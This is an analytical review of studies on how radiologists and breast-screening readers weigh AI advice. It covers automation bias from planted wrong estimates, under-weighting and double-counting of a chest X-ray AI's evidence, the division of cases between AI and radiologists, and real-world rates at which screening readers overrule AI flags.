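Radiologists' grades show only part of the effect of wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) asked 20 radiology residents (doctors in specialist training) to grade cases and choose the next step: annual screening, a follow-up scan after a short interval, additional imaging or a biopsy.

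The residents read written case descriptions and saw no images. ChatGPT-4 Turbo generated 15 fictional cases, and two breast radiologists edited them and agreed on the right answers. Each description came with an AI's percentage estimate of cancer risk and a short interpretation. The researchers wrote two versions of every case, one with a fitting estimate and one with an estimate 33 to 80 percentage points away from it. Each resident saw only one version of each case.

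Residents chose the right next step in 84.0% of cases when the AI's estimate was correct and 67.3% when it was wrong. The share of correct grades also fell, from 72.7% to 62.0%, but that difference could be due to chance. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues conclude that trainees often judge independently when they grade a case but rely on the AI when they decide what to do next.

The evidence for that conclusion is limited. In 93 cases residents gave the right grade despite a wrong estimate, but in 18 of these (19.4%) they chose the next step that the wrong estimate implied. No resident saw both versions of a case, so nobody observed them changing their minds. The paper contrasts these 18 cases with the reverse combination, a wrong grade and the right next step, which it reports in 4.3% of evaluations. That figure is too low to fit the paper's own totals. Residents chose the right next step in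 101 of the 150 cases with wrong estimates, and at most 75 of those (93 minus 18) can also have had the right grade. That leaves at least 26 cases (17% of the 150) with a wrong grade.

A resident can grade a case correctly and still choose the wrong next step for the patient. A hospital that compared only her grades with the software's would count the 18 cases where this happened as successful oversight.

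Nearly all the drop in accuracy occurred among residents in their first three years. They chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases with correct estimates and 45.3% with wrong ones. When the patient had cancer, a falsely low estimate cut their share of right decisions from 92% to 48%. Accuracy hardly changed among fourth- and fifth-year residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging. They were right in 90.7% of cases with correct estimates and 89.3% with wrong ones.

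These senior residents resisted wrong advice far better than the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment, which is less surprising given the difference in tasks. A written description already contains the findings, so a trained reader mostly has to apply rules to them. A reader looking at an image must first decide what she is seeing, and wrong advice can influence that decision as well as how she applies the rules.

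The junior residents had some doubts about the AI's wrong estimates, but evidently not enough to reject them. Asked to rate their confidence in the AI's estimate from 1 to 5, they gave wrong estimates a median of 3 and correct ones a median of 4. The senior residents gave wrong estimates a 1.

### Reading first without AI

The most common recommendation is that radiologists should form their own opinion before they see the AI's. Pesapane calls this the cheapest available protection, and his team includes it in its proposals for safer practice. The team's experiment gives the idea little support, because readers followed wrong grades about as often whether they saw the AI's grade before or after making their own reading. On half of the altered cases, readers saw the AI's grade only after a first reading, and in 61 of 180 such readings (33.9%) they gave up a correct first impression for the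 AI's wrong grade. When the AI's grade came first, they followed the wrong grade in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). With heatmaps, the numbers were 31 when readers made their own reading first and 32 when the AI's grade came first.

Results with older-style computer marks are more encouraging. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants who searched a mammogram before seeing the marks missed fewer cancers overall than those who had the marks from the start, without raising more false alarms. Knowing that the marks would follow did not seem to make the first group search carelessly.

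When the marks were correct, however, participants who searched first missed 11% of cancers, compared with 6% for those who saw the marks immediately. If the software marks nearly every cancer correctly, searching first could therefore do more harm than good, because the five-point increase in misses would apply to nearly every cancer.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had ten residents grade 223 breasts unaided, then grade them again four weeks later with a commercial AI system's ordinary output and their own first grades in front of them. The residents changed 9.7% of their grades, more often upwards than downwards. Of the breasts that experts considered suspicious enough for a grade of 4 or 5, the residents gave such a grade to 72.0% the first time and 82.3% the second.

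Some of that gain may come from rereading the images, since no group took a second look without AI. The residents' reasons are also less reassuring than their grades. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues report that when residents changed their confidence but not the grade, they attributed 83.4% of those changes to trust in the AI rather than to anything they had found by re-examining the image.

Researchers do not yet know when it is best to show AI output to radiologists. Gommers, a researcher on the 2025 eye-tracking study, said in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* that her team was comparing support that appears as soon as the radiologist opens an examination with support that appears only on request.

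### Showing uncertainty and warning readers

Dratsch suggested showing radiologists how confident the system is in each output, teaching them how it reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. His experiment tested none of these measures.

Jeff Hall's *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (2026) reports from a radiology conference that Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital and her colleagues have since tested a display of the AI's uncertainty. The display places each mammogram in one of three zones: the AI's positive result is reliable, its negative result is reliable, or the radiologist should use her own judgement. Radiologists' average sensitivity was 61.7% without AI, 73.3% with a standard AI score and 95% with the zones.

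This is a large improvement, but the test cases were unlike those in normal screening. When radiologists read them unaided, about a third of the women they called healthy had cancer, whereas in a real screening programme almost none do. The zones produced no statistically significant change in specificity or in the readers' overall ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue. Bahl calls for larger studies.

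These averages also do not show what happened when the AI was wrong. The zones should help most when the AI is wrong and the display marks the case as uncertain, because the radiologist then knows to rely on her own judgment. A cancer in the zone for reliable negative results would be more dangerous than one with an ordinary low score, because the wrong result would also be labeled reliable.

Warnings have the weakest support. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* compared different tutorials for an AI that helps radiologists assess lung nodules, small spots on a chest scan that may be cancer. Neither the type of tutorial nor the type of AI output made a significant difference to the radiologists' assessments. But they changed their follow-up advice in only 12 of 140 assessments after seeing the AI's results, so the study was unlikely to detect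 any effect of the tutorials on that advice.

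## An experiment in which radiologists gave correct AI advice too little weight

Experiments with planted errors test how radiologists handle wrong advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) instead studied how far radiologists move, and how far they should move, towards the opinion of a real AI that was usually right.

The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. The experiment ran from January to May 2022, according to the trial's registration, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, 2023). Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) have since revised the analysis, which covers 227 professional radiologists and the X-rays of 324 past patients at Stanford.

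### With and without AI, with and without the patient's history

Each radiologist read some X-rays alone, some with the AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history and some with both. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had. This information can help a radiologist interpret an ambiguous image. For example, a cloudy patch on the lung is probably pus from pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough.

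For each possible finding, radiologists used a slider to estimate its probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The AI's advice was also a probability, with no mark or heatmap on the image. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the central part of the chest.

Most of the radiologists (159) read X-rays of 60 patients each and never saw the same patient twice. Another 33, who worked for a Vietnamese hospital group, read X-rays of 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same X-ray. The remaining 35 read X-rays of 50 patients without AI and then again with it. Each radiologist in these last two groups therefore assessed the same images with and without the AI's advice.

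Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the team used a panel of five experienced chest specialists as its standard. A finding counted as present if the average probability the panel assigned to it was above 50%. An "error" in this experiment therefore means disagreement with the panel.

### No gain on average

The AI had an accuracy of 0.85, measured as the chance that it ranked a patient with the finding above one without it. It was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the AI's prediction with the radiologist's unaided opinion reached 0.88, so the radiologists' opinions added a little useful information.

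The AI's lead over the radiologists depends on whose judgments count as correct. When the team used the participants' pooled opinions as the standard instead of the panel's, the AI was more accurate than only 43% to 48% of participants. That standard may favour the participants, who could share habits that the specialists do not, but the result still weakens the claim that the AI is more accurate than most radiologists.

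Seeing the AI's prediction moved radiologists' own probabilities about 18% closer to it. Their average error was 0.226 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they had only the X-ray, and the AI's prediction changed it by just 0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero. The clinical history reduced the error by 4%. Readings with the AI also took about 4% longer.

The AI's predictions reduced radiologists' errors in some cases and increased them in others, and these effects cancel out in the average. When the AI put the probability of a finding below 20%, radiologists made smaller errors with its help. When its prediction was in the middle of the scale, they made larger errors, and their follow-up decisions also got worse.

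The team also sorted cases by the radiologist's unaided opinion. The AI helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that a finding was absent. Some of this may be chance, because a worse answer tends to follow an unusually good one, with or without AI. Sorting by the AI's prediction avoids this problem, so the evidence that uncertain predictions did harm is stronger.

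*Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of studies of three-dimensional mammography, also found no significant gain from AI assistance for either junior or senior radiologists.

### How to combine two opinions

Bayes' rule shows how a radiologist should use the AI's prediction. Suppose 20% of similar patients have the finding, so the odds are 1 to 4. The radiologist then sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with the finding as in those without it. She multiplies the odds by four, which makes them 1 to 1, or a 50% probability.

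The AI also gives this patient a 50% chance of having the finding. Since only 20% of patients have it, this output must be four times as common in patients with the finding as in those without. If the two opinions are independent given the truth, the radiologist can multiply the odds by four again, which gives 4 to 1, or 80%. Independence here means that, once we know whether a patient has the finding, the radiologist's opinion doesn't help us predict the AI's. Two opinions of 50% combine to give 80% because each is evidence for a finding that only 20% of patients have.

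Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

final log-odds = prior log-odds + radiologist's evidence + AI's evidence.

In the example, −1.39 + 1.39 + 1.39 = 1.39, which is again 80%.

But the radiologist and the AI looked at the same X-ray. If both reacted to the same shadow, the AI's 50% may add nothing, and she should stay at 50%. It may even be evidence against the finding. Suppose the AI usually gives 80% when an X-ray looks like this to a radiologist and the patient has the finding. If, among patients whose X-rays look like this, an output as low as 50% is twice as common in those without the finding as in those with it, she should halve her odds, which lowers her probability to 33%.

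A radiologist who combined the evidence correctly would not do worse on average with the AI, since she could leave her opinion unchanged when its output added nothing. Uncertain predictions made the radiologists' errors larger, which shows that they were combining the evidence incorrectly.

### Too little weight, and evidence counted twice

To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues estimated two weights:

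reported log-odds = d × (log-odds from her own reading) + b × (AI's evidence).

The radiologist's own reading includes the prior here. If she updates correctly, the weight on her own reading (d) and the weight on the AI's evidence (b) both equal 1. The team estimated d at 0.88 and b at 0.26, so radiologists kept most of their own opinion and gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight. The paper calls this form of under-reliance "automation neglect".

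Suppose the AI gives a patient a 5% chance of having a condition, and the radiologist's reading leaves her own estimate at the prior of 20%. If the two opinions are independent, she should lower her estimate to 5%. With the estimated weights, she lowers it only to about 16%, which is better than 20% but worse than copying the AI's estimate.

Giving the AI too little weight cannot by itself explain why its advice did harm. A radiologist who gives her own opinion full weight and adjusts too little to the AI's advice still adjusts in the right direction, so if the advice changes her decision, it improves it. To explain the harm, the team compared models in which radiologists allow for the overlap between their evidence and the AI's with one in which they treat the two as independent. The model that ignored the overlap fitted best and was the only one to reproduce the larger errors radiologists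 made when the AI's predictions were uncertain.

In the example of the lower-than-expected 50%, the right answer was 33%, but a radiologist who ignores the overlap and uses the estimated weights goes up to 59%. The team estimates that ignoring the overlap leads radiologists to adjust in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, the AI increased their average error by 0.042, whereas correct updating would have reduced it by 0.085.

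The two mistakes partly offset each other, because giving the AI little weight limits the error from double counting. Telling a radiologist to trust the AI more would help when it is confident and right, but would make her assessment worse when she is counting the same shadow twice. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) build a general theory of this problem in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*. In their theory, whether advice helps or impairs a person depends on both the AI's capability and how much its information overlaps with the person's.

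The team did not preregister its comparison of models. The weights also depend on taking the radiologists' percentages literally, and people who say 90% may be right less often than that. When the team corrected the unaided percentages to match how often the findings were present, the weights became 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own opinion. The model in which radiologists ignore the overlap still fitted best. So the evidence that radiologists double-count is stronger than the evidence that they give their own opinion much more weight than the AI's.

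Distrust does not seem to be the main reason the radiologists gave the AI's advice too little weight. Before they started, they saw 50 of the AI's predictions and learned that it had performed at or near expert level. Afterwards, only 16% said they thought it was inaccurate. The team also offered some of the radiologists, chosen at random, a $120 bonus for accuracy, but this made no significant difference to the results.

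### Which radiologists benefited

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, examined 15 findings using data from 140 of the same radiologists. On a scale from 0 to 100, AI assistance reduced error by 1.4 points for the radiologist who gained most and increased it by 1.3 points for the radiologist who lost most. Without AI, the radiologists' errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so the effect was large enough to change a radiologist's rank among colleagues.

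Years of experience, a specialty in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI assistance, either separately or together. When Yu and colleagues used all three to split the radiologists into a group expected to gain less and a group expected to gain more, the average gains were 0.09 and 0.07 points, respectively. The uncertainty around both figures is about 0.3 points either way, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

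This seems to conflict with Dratsch's experiment, in which very experienced radiologists resisted wrong grades much better than beginners. But that experiment measured accuracy after planted errors, while Yu and colleagues measured the net effect of an AI that was mostly right. Experienced radiologists who reject more bad advice may also reject more good advice, in which case they would not necessarily gain more from the AI overall.

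Less skilled radiologists did not reliably gain more from AI than skilled ones either. Yu and colleagues found a strong link between low skill and improvement when they measured both on the same cases, but it was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases. Using the same cases can mislead because a radiologist who has bad luck without AI will look both unskilled and much improved with it. Radiologists who were better without AI generally remained better with it. A meta-analysis of fracture diagnosis, *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, similarly found that junior doctors using AI were less accurate than senior ones, after adjusting for the type of scan.

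The effect of the AI's advice depended on its accuracy. When the AI's prediction was within 20 points of the panel's probability, radiologists' errors shrank by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, which happened in only 371 readings, their errors grew by 17 points.

AI predictions that were too low also did less harm than predictions that were too high by the same amount, and some even helped, possibly because the radiologists tended to overestimate. For the two main findings, they gave an average probability of 23%, while the panel judged the finding to be present in about 15% of cases. An AI prediction that was too low would have moved their estimates closer to the right answer.

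Daniel Martin's *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) reanalyses the same dataset and offers a better predictor of who gains from the AI. According to Agarwal and colleagues' summary, radiologists who judged their own accuracy better gained more. This makes sense, because someone who overrates her own reading will give a second opinion too little weight even if she thinks highly of its source. The finding still needs testing on new radiologists, because a reanalysis shares any peculiarities of the original sample.

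Yu and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure how each radiologist responds to the AI on realistic test cases before deciding whether to give her the AI.

### Dividing the cases

If radiologists are bad at combining the AI's prediction with their own judgment, a hospital could divide cases between them and the AI instead. Agarwal and colleagues propose using the AI's prediction to decide whether each case goes to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, it did better alone than radiologists who saw its prediction. When it was uncertain, radiologists did better than the AI, but they did worse if they saw its prediction.

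The best division of cases between the AI and radiologists depends on the cost of a missed finding. The team assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10, and inferred from the radiologists' own follow-up decisions that a false alarm is typically about half as bad as a miss. On these assumptions, the AI should decide almost every airspace opacity case if a miss costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should take over more cases, up to 51%, and read most of those without the AI. Even the division with the fewest errors would save $4.90 a patient compared with having a radiologist read every case.

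The best division of cases would be very different if radiologists updated correctly. Once a miss cost more than about $100, the share of cases going to a radiologist who could see the prediction would grow rapidly. Even at $10,000 a miss, the AI would handle 21% of cases alone, because the radiologist would have reached the same decision. The case for keeping radiologists and AI apart therefore depends on radiologists' mistakes in updating, and training that corrected those mistakes would weaken it.

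This calculation would be hard to apply in a working hospital, partly because it treats each finding separately, while a radiologist reading a chest X-ray looks for all of them at once. If the AI can confidently rule out airspace opacity but not a broken rib, somebody still has to open the image, and much of the saving disappears. Agarwal and colleagues accept that their approach suits cases where the treating doctor is asking about one particular finding.

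In automated cases, the clinical history, which only the radiologist has, would also go unused, and nobody would be there to catch CheXpert's confident mistakes. The calculation includes those mistakes as they occurred among 324 patients from one health system, but a sample of that size might not include a rare and dangerous kind of failure. The AI's rank also fell when the team changed the standard, so a hospital that trusted a different panel might automate fewer cases.

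Finally, the radiologists might behave differently under the new arrangement. In the experiment they read a mixture of easy and hard cases. A radiologist who knows that the AI has already removed the easy ones may expect disease more often, and she would infer from a missing prediction that the AI was unsure.

### Later work on the division of labour

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) address this last problem with a method that allows people's beliefs and effort to change with the arrangement. They tested it in an online experiment that asked people to judge whether factual claims were true. The amended plan, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2024), describes a second round in which 2,000 participants each judged eight claims in every information condition.

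These participants also gave the AI too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement and less because they doubted the AI. This fits Martin's result for the radiologists. The participants also put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction.

As in radiology, the best policy for fact-checking was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give people the uncertain ones. The radiologists did better on uncertain X-rays without the AI's prediction, whereas the best policy for the fact-checkers was to show it to them. This difference matters little in practice, because showing the prediction added a negligible benefit once the AI was deciding the confident cases. Most of the gain in both experiments came from choosing whether the AI or a person decided each case. However, checking claims online is very different from reading X-rays, and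 the fact-checkers were not specialists with years of training.

*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) takes the readings of the 159 radiologists who saw each patient once and applies another method for deciding whether to use the AI, the radiologist or both. Like Martin's paper, it is a new analysis of the old data and cannot show whether the original findings would recur with other radiologists or a newer AI. CheXpert was three years old when the experiment took place. With a more accurate AI, a radiologist would have less to add and would lose more accuracy by giving its advice a quarter of its proper weight.

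A radiologist might also learn to use AI better over time. The experiment was too short to show this. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an approved AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. Over more than 100,000 scans, the share of the AI's positive results that radiologists rejected fell from 30% at first to 12% by the second year. Individuals still differed widely, with some rejecting half of the positive results and others almost none.

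The fall could mean that radiologists learned to give the AI the weight it deserved, or that they began checking less carefully. Patient mortality did not change, but it depends on too many things besides how radiologists read these scans to show which explanation is right.

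## Breast screening in Britain, Sweden and Germany: when readers overrule the AI

European breast screening programmes used arbitration to settle disagreements between readers long before they tried AI. When an AI replaces one reader, the arbitration panel can overrule it by deciding not to recall a woman it flagged. The panel also has a human colleague's opinion of the same images, which radiologists in most experiments lack.

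### An AI as the second reader

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this arrangement in a study called AIMS. They took old mammograms of 50,000 women from two London screening centres and excluded about 9% of them, mostly because the AI could not process the images. For the rest, they compared the recall opinions of the two original readers with those of the first reader and Google's mammography AI, which replaced the second reader. Under each centre's own rules, 8,732 cases needed arbitration, and 22 readers working in pairs decided them.

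Each pair looked at the woman's mammogram and her previous one, if she had one. Then they saw the first reader's notes and, in the AI version, the AI's boxes around suspicious areas. They saw no score or explanation from the AI. Medical records showed which women were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months.

The arbitration panels overruled the AI on 2,307 (74%) of the 3,124 healthy women it had flagged. After arbitration, specificity was 96.8% with the AI and 96.5% with two human readers, and sensitivity was 49.2% and 48.0%, respectively. Sensitivity looks low because the study counted cancers diagnosed up to three years later, many of which no reader could have seen at the time. By the study's preset standard, the AI was no worse than a second human reader.

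The results changed greatly during arbitration, but the averages don't show this. The table gives the share of cancers that at least one of the two readers flagged and the share that still led to recall after the panel's decision.

| When doctors found the cancer | Two people: flagged | Two people: recalled | Person and AI: flagged | Person and AI: recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screen (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
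| Between screens (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| At the next screen (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

The human readers score 100% by definition, because these are the cancers they found at the time. Of the cancers found later, a person and the AI together flagged about a third, more than twice the share that two people flagged. The panels then rejected most of these cases, and little of the AI's advantage remained.

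### Ninety-three dismissed cancers

The panels overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers. Another 28 were interval cancers, and the next screen found the other 52.

The paper's figures imply that the AI had flagged about 105 of the 371 cancers that the original screening did not find. The panels dismissed 80 of those flags, or 76%, almost exactly the rate at which they dismissed the AI's false alarms. They dismissed only about 4% of its flags on cancers that the original readers had found. The panels could therefore tell good flags from bad ones when a human reader had also seen the cancer, but they seem to have had almost no ability to do so for the cancers the original readers had not found, where the AI might have helped.

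Many of these cancers may have been impossible to confirm from the images. Researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 women, and the AI had boxed the wrong place in 36 of those 84. A panel that dismissed such a flag because it saw healthy tissue in the box was right about the box, even though the woman had cancer elsewhere in her breasts. If the panel had recalled her, doctors would have started by investigating the wrong spot and might not have found the tumour.

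In another 24 women, the AI had marked only the cancer. In 20, it had marked the cancer along with other areas, and in the remaining four it had marked one cancer correctly and missed another. The dismissed cases averaged 1.27 false boxes each, compared with 0.12 among healthy women. Warren and colleagues suggest that the extra boxes may have led panels to distrust the correct one. Readers were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the dismissed cancers, compared with 48% of all the AI cases they arbitrated.

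Whether the panels did more good than harm depends on how heavily one weighs a missed cancer against a false alarm. Of their 2,400 overrides of the AI's flags, 2,307 (96%) correctly spared a healthy woman a recall, and 93 dismissed a cancer. If one missed cancer counts as much as ten false alarms, the overrides prevented harm equal to 2,307 false alarms and caused harm equal to 930. If a missed cancer counts as much as 30 false alarms, the overrides did more harm than good, unless one leaves out the cancers for which the AI had marked the wrong place.

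Human panels also behaved differently from simulated ones. Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, evaluated the same version of the AI on 115,973 mammograms. When they simulated its use as second reader, cancer detection rose by 17.7%. When people arbitrated in AIMS, detection rose from 7.6 to 7.8 per 1,000 women, a difference that could be due to chance. The two studies used different sets of mammograms, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the benefit predicted in simulations depends on people accepting flags that they in fact reject.

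### More arbitration, and the limits of old cases

Replacing the second reader with AI halved the number of first and second readings done by people, but it created more disagreements to settle. One centre sends only disagreements to arbitration, and its arbitration caseload rose by 142%, from 891 to 2,158. The other already arbitrated every recall, and its caseload rose by 22%, from 2,558 to 3,125. Readers at the first centre had flagged fewer healthy women, so the AI, which flagged at about the same rate at both centres, disagreed with them more often.

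Warren and colleagues estimate that the AI would still cut reading time by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second if an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. Applying that multiple to the paper's counts gives a saving of about a third at each centre. Either saving is substantial, but some of the work moves from routine readers to arbitrators, who may be in shorter supply.

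AIMS has an advantage over a simulation because human readers made real judgements, but their decisions did not affect patients. The readers also knew which cases involved the AI. To keep the comparison fair, the team had them arbitrate the cases read by two humans afresh too, instead of using the decisions made years earlier. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before, although all had trained on 100 cases that showed the AI's output beside the true result. In a survey afterwards, 15 of 21 said they "somewhat trusted" the AI. Twelve said it was unreliable because it flagged too many calcifications, and twelve said it was unreliable on women with earlier mammograms. Readers who worked with it for a year might learn which of its flags deserve attention.

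The study's use of old cases creates a bigger uncertainty. If doctors diagnosed a cancer at the next screen, three years later, nobody knows whether further tests would have found it if the panel had recalled the woman the first time. The 80 dismissed cancers that came to light later are therefore an upper limit on the number of earlier diagnoses missed because of the panels' overrides.

### Live use in Aberdeen

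When readers recall a woman in a working clinic, further tests soon show whether she has cancer. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on GEMINI, a study carried out in Aberdeen's screening service. Two people read each mammogram as usual and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the AI's output. If they decided against recall but the AI recommended it, two or three senior readers reviewed the case again, with the areas flagged by the AI outlined on the images.

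Among 10,889 women, the AI produced 1,345 of these extra flags. The senior readers recalled 55 women and overruled the AI on the other 1,290 (96%). Eleven of the 55 had cancer, on top of the 106 women whose cancers routine reading had found. Seven of the 11 cancers were invasive, and three of the other four were high-grade ductal carcinoma in situ.

Four of the 11 women had already been through arbitration. In each case, one of the original readers had wanted to recall the woman, but a colleague had wrongly overruled that reader. The AI's flag led people to reverse the decision.

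Readers spent less than 30 seconds on 63% of the flags and recalled 0.8% of the women in those cases. They recalled 16.7% when they spent one to two minutes and 31.3% when they spent longer. De Vries and colleagues take the short times as a sign that senior readers were willing and able to assess the AI's opinion critically and override it quickly. An experienced reader can recognise a calcified artery in seconds, but a reader who had stopped taking the flags seriously would also dismiss them in seconds, and the times alone don't show which happened. It is somewhat reassuring that three of the 11 cancers came from reviews of less than 30 seconds, so readers were paying attention in at least some of the quick reviews.

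The AI's settings contributed a lot to the high override rate, because readers who get many weak flags will overrule nearly all of them, however much they respect the software. The team ran the AI at a fairly sensitive threshold so that they could later work out what a stricter one would have done. The stricter threshold would have produced 896 extra flags, 45 recalls and ten detected cancers. The other 449 flags led to ten recalls and one detected cancer. The manufacturer had also recommended recalibrating the AI before the study, but the team had no time to do so, and the AI flagged more women than it had in an earlier test on the clinic's records.

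### Earlier mammograms

The readers in Aberdeen gave a reason for each area they dismissed. They said 53.6% of these areas had not changed noticeably since the woman's previous mammogram, 30.2% looked benign, and 7.0% were calcified blood vessels.

Comparing a mammogram with earlier ones provides strong evidence in screening. A dense patch may look suspicious in a single image, but if it looked the same three years ago, it is probably harmless, because most cancers would have grown. The AIs in AIMS and GEMINI did not make this comparison, so the readers had information that the AIs did not use.

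Even good independent information can lead readers to override the AI wrongly. In AIMS, 75% of the women whose cancers the panels dismissed had earlier mammograms, compared with 51% of all the women in the AI arm's arbitrations. Readers said the earlier images had changed their decision in about two-thirds of the dismissed cases that had them, or roughly 46 of the 93 dismissed cancers. Some tumours grow slowly or change in ways that are hard to see, and their apparent stability gives false reassurance. Across all arbitrated cases with earlier images, readers said the images had changed their decision almost as often (60%), so there is no sign that they misused the images specifically when cancer was present.

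Both British teams suggest giving the AI the earlier mammograms as a remedy. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 three-dimensional mammography examinations, in which adding earlier scans did not significantly change how well a commercial AI separated women with cancer from women without it. That AI may have made poor use of the earlier scans. A measure of overall accuracy could also miss an improvement confined to the kind of stable, suspicious-looking patch that readers in Aberdeen kept dismissing.

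### Following up the women whom readers did not recall

Women whom the readers do not recall are not due for screening again for three years, so only follow-up can show which overrides were wrong. GEMINI's results appeared before three years had passed, and the team planned to track interval cancers through the clinic's usual audits.

A few of the 1,290 women will develop cancer even if the AI's flags meant nothing. In the AIMS data, about three women in 1,000 had an interval cancer and about five in 1,000 had a cancer found at the next screen. At those rates, any group of 1,290 women would have ten or eleven cancers. If follow-up in Aberdeen finds about that many, the dismissed flags carried almost no information and the readers lost nothing by rejecting them. If it finds 40, the readers dismissed useful information. The best comparison would be with women in Aberdeen whom neither the readers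 nor the AI flagged, because cancer rates vary between places.

But a count would not be enough. Researchers would have to check whether each cancer appeared in the area the AI had outlined, since in AIMS it often did not. They would also have to review the original images to judge whether a reader could reasonably have recalled the woman. And they would have to include cancers found at the next screen, which made up more than half of the dismissed cancers in AIMS and which an audit of interval cancers would leave out.

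### Flags from an AI and flags from a colleague

The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD allows a direct comparison between AI and radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that an AI served as an independent third reader alongside two radiologists, who did not see its results. Every case that any of the three flagged then went to a consensus discussion. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the results for the study's 54,991 women.

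| Who flagged the woman | Share recalled after discussion | Share of those recalled who had cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alone | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist alone | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| The AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% |

Out of 1,000 women whom only the AI had flagged, the radiologists would have recalled 46 and found about ten cancers, compared with 142 recalls and about five cancers out of 1,000 women whom only one radiologist had flagged. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*, the lead author, Karin Dembrower of the Karolinska Institute, considers the lower recall rate for the AI's flags the most important finding.

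The radiologists seem to have required stronger evidence before acting on a flag from the AI, which would fit the finding that radiologists reading chest X-rays gave an AI's evidence too little weight. They also gave little weight to the absence of an AI flag. When both radiologists had flagged a woman and the AI had not, the discussion led to recall more than half the time, and only one in 40 of the recalled women had cancer.

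These figures do not prove that the radiologists should have recalled more of the women whom only the AI had flagged. The 22% is an average over the women they recalled, who presumably looked the most suspicious. The next most suspicious women may have been far less likely to have cancer. If a few of the AI's flags were very good and a great many were useless, readers who sorted them perfectly would also have a low recall rate and a high yield. As in Aberdeen, only later diagnoses among the women they did not recall can show whether they should have recalled more, and the team planned to analyse interval cancers.

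### Warnings after a first reading in Germany

PRAIM, a study in the German screening programme, used an AI that gave an output only when its confidence was high. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. The AI labelled the least suspicious 57% of examinations "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it prepared a warning called the safety net. The radiologist first read these examinations without help, and the warning appeared only if she judged the images unsuspicious. It marked the suspicious area, and she could then keep or change her decision.

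The warning appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists rejected it 1,156 times (52%) and changed their assessment 1,077 times. A woman was then recalled only if a consensus conference agreed. The conference recalled 541 of the 1,077 women, and 204 of those recalled had cancer.

| | Extra flags that led to recall | Cancer among the women recalled | Cancers found per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMINI | 4.1% | 20% | 0.8 |
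| ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0 |
| PRAIM safety net | 24% | 38% | 9.1 |

German readers accepted far more of the AI's advice than readers in Aberdeen or Stockholm, but this is weak evidence of how much they trusted it. The override rate here depends on the quality of the flags at least as much as on readers' attitudes. The German safety net warned readers on fewer than one examination in 100, whereas the AI in Aberdeen raised an extra flag on one in eight. The German AI also used earlier mammograms when they were available, which should have spared readers some of the false alarms that British readers dismissed.

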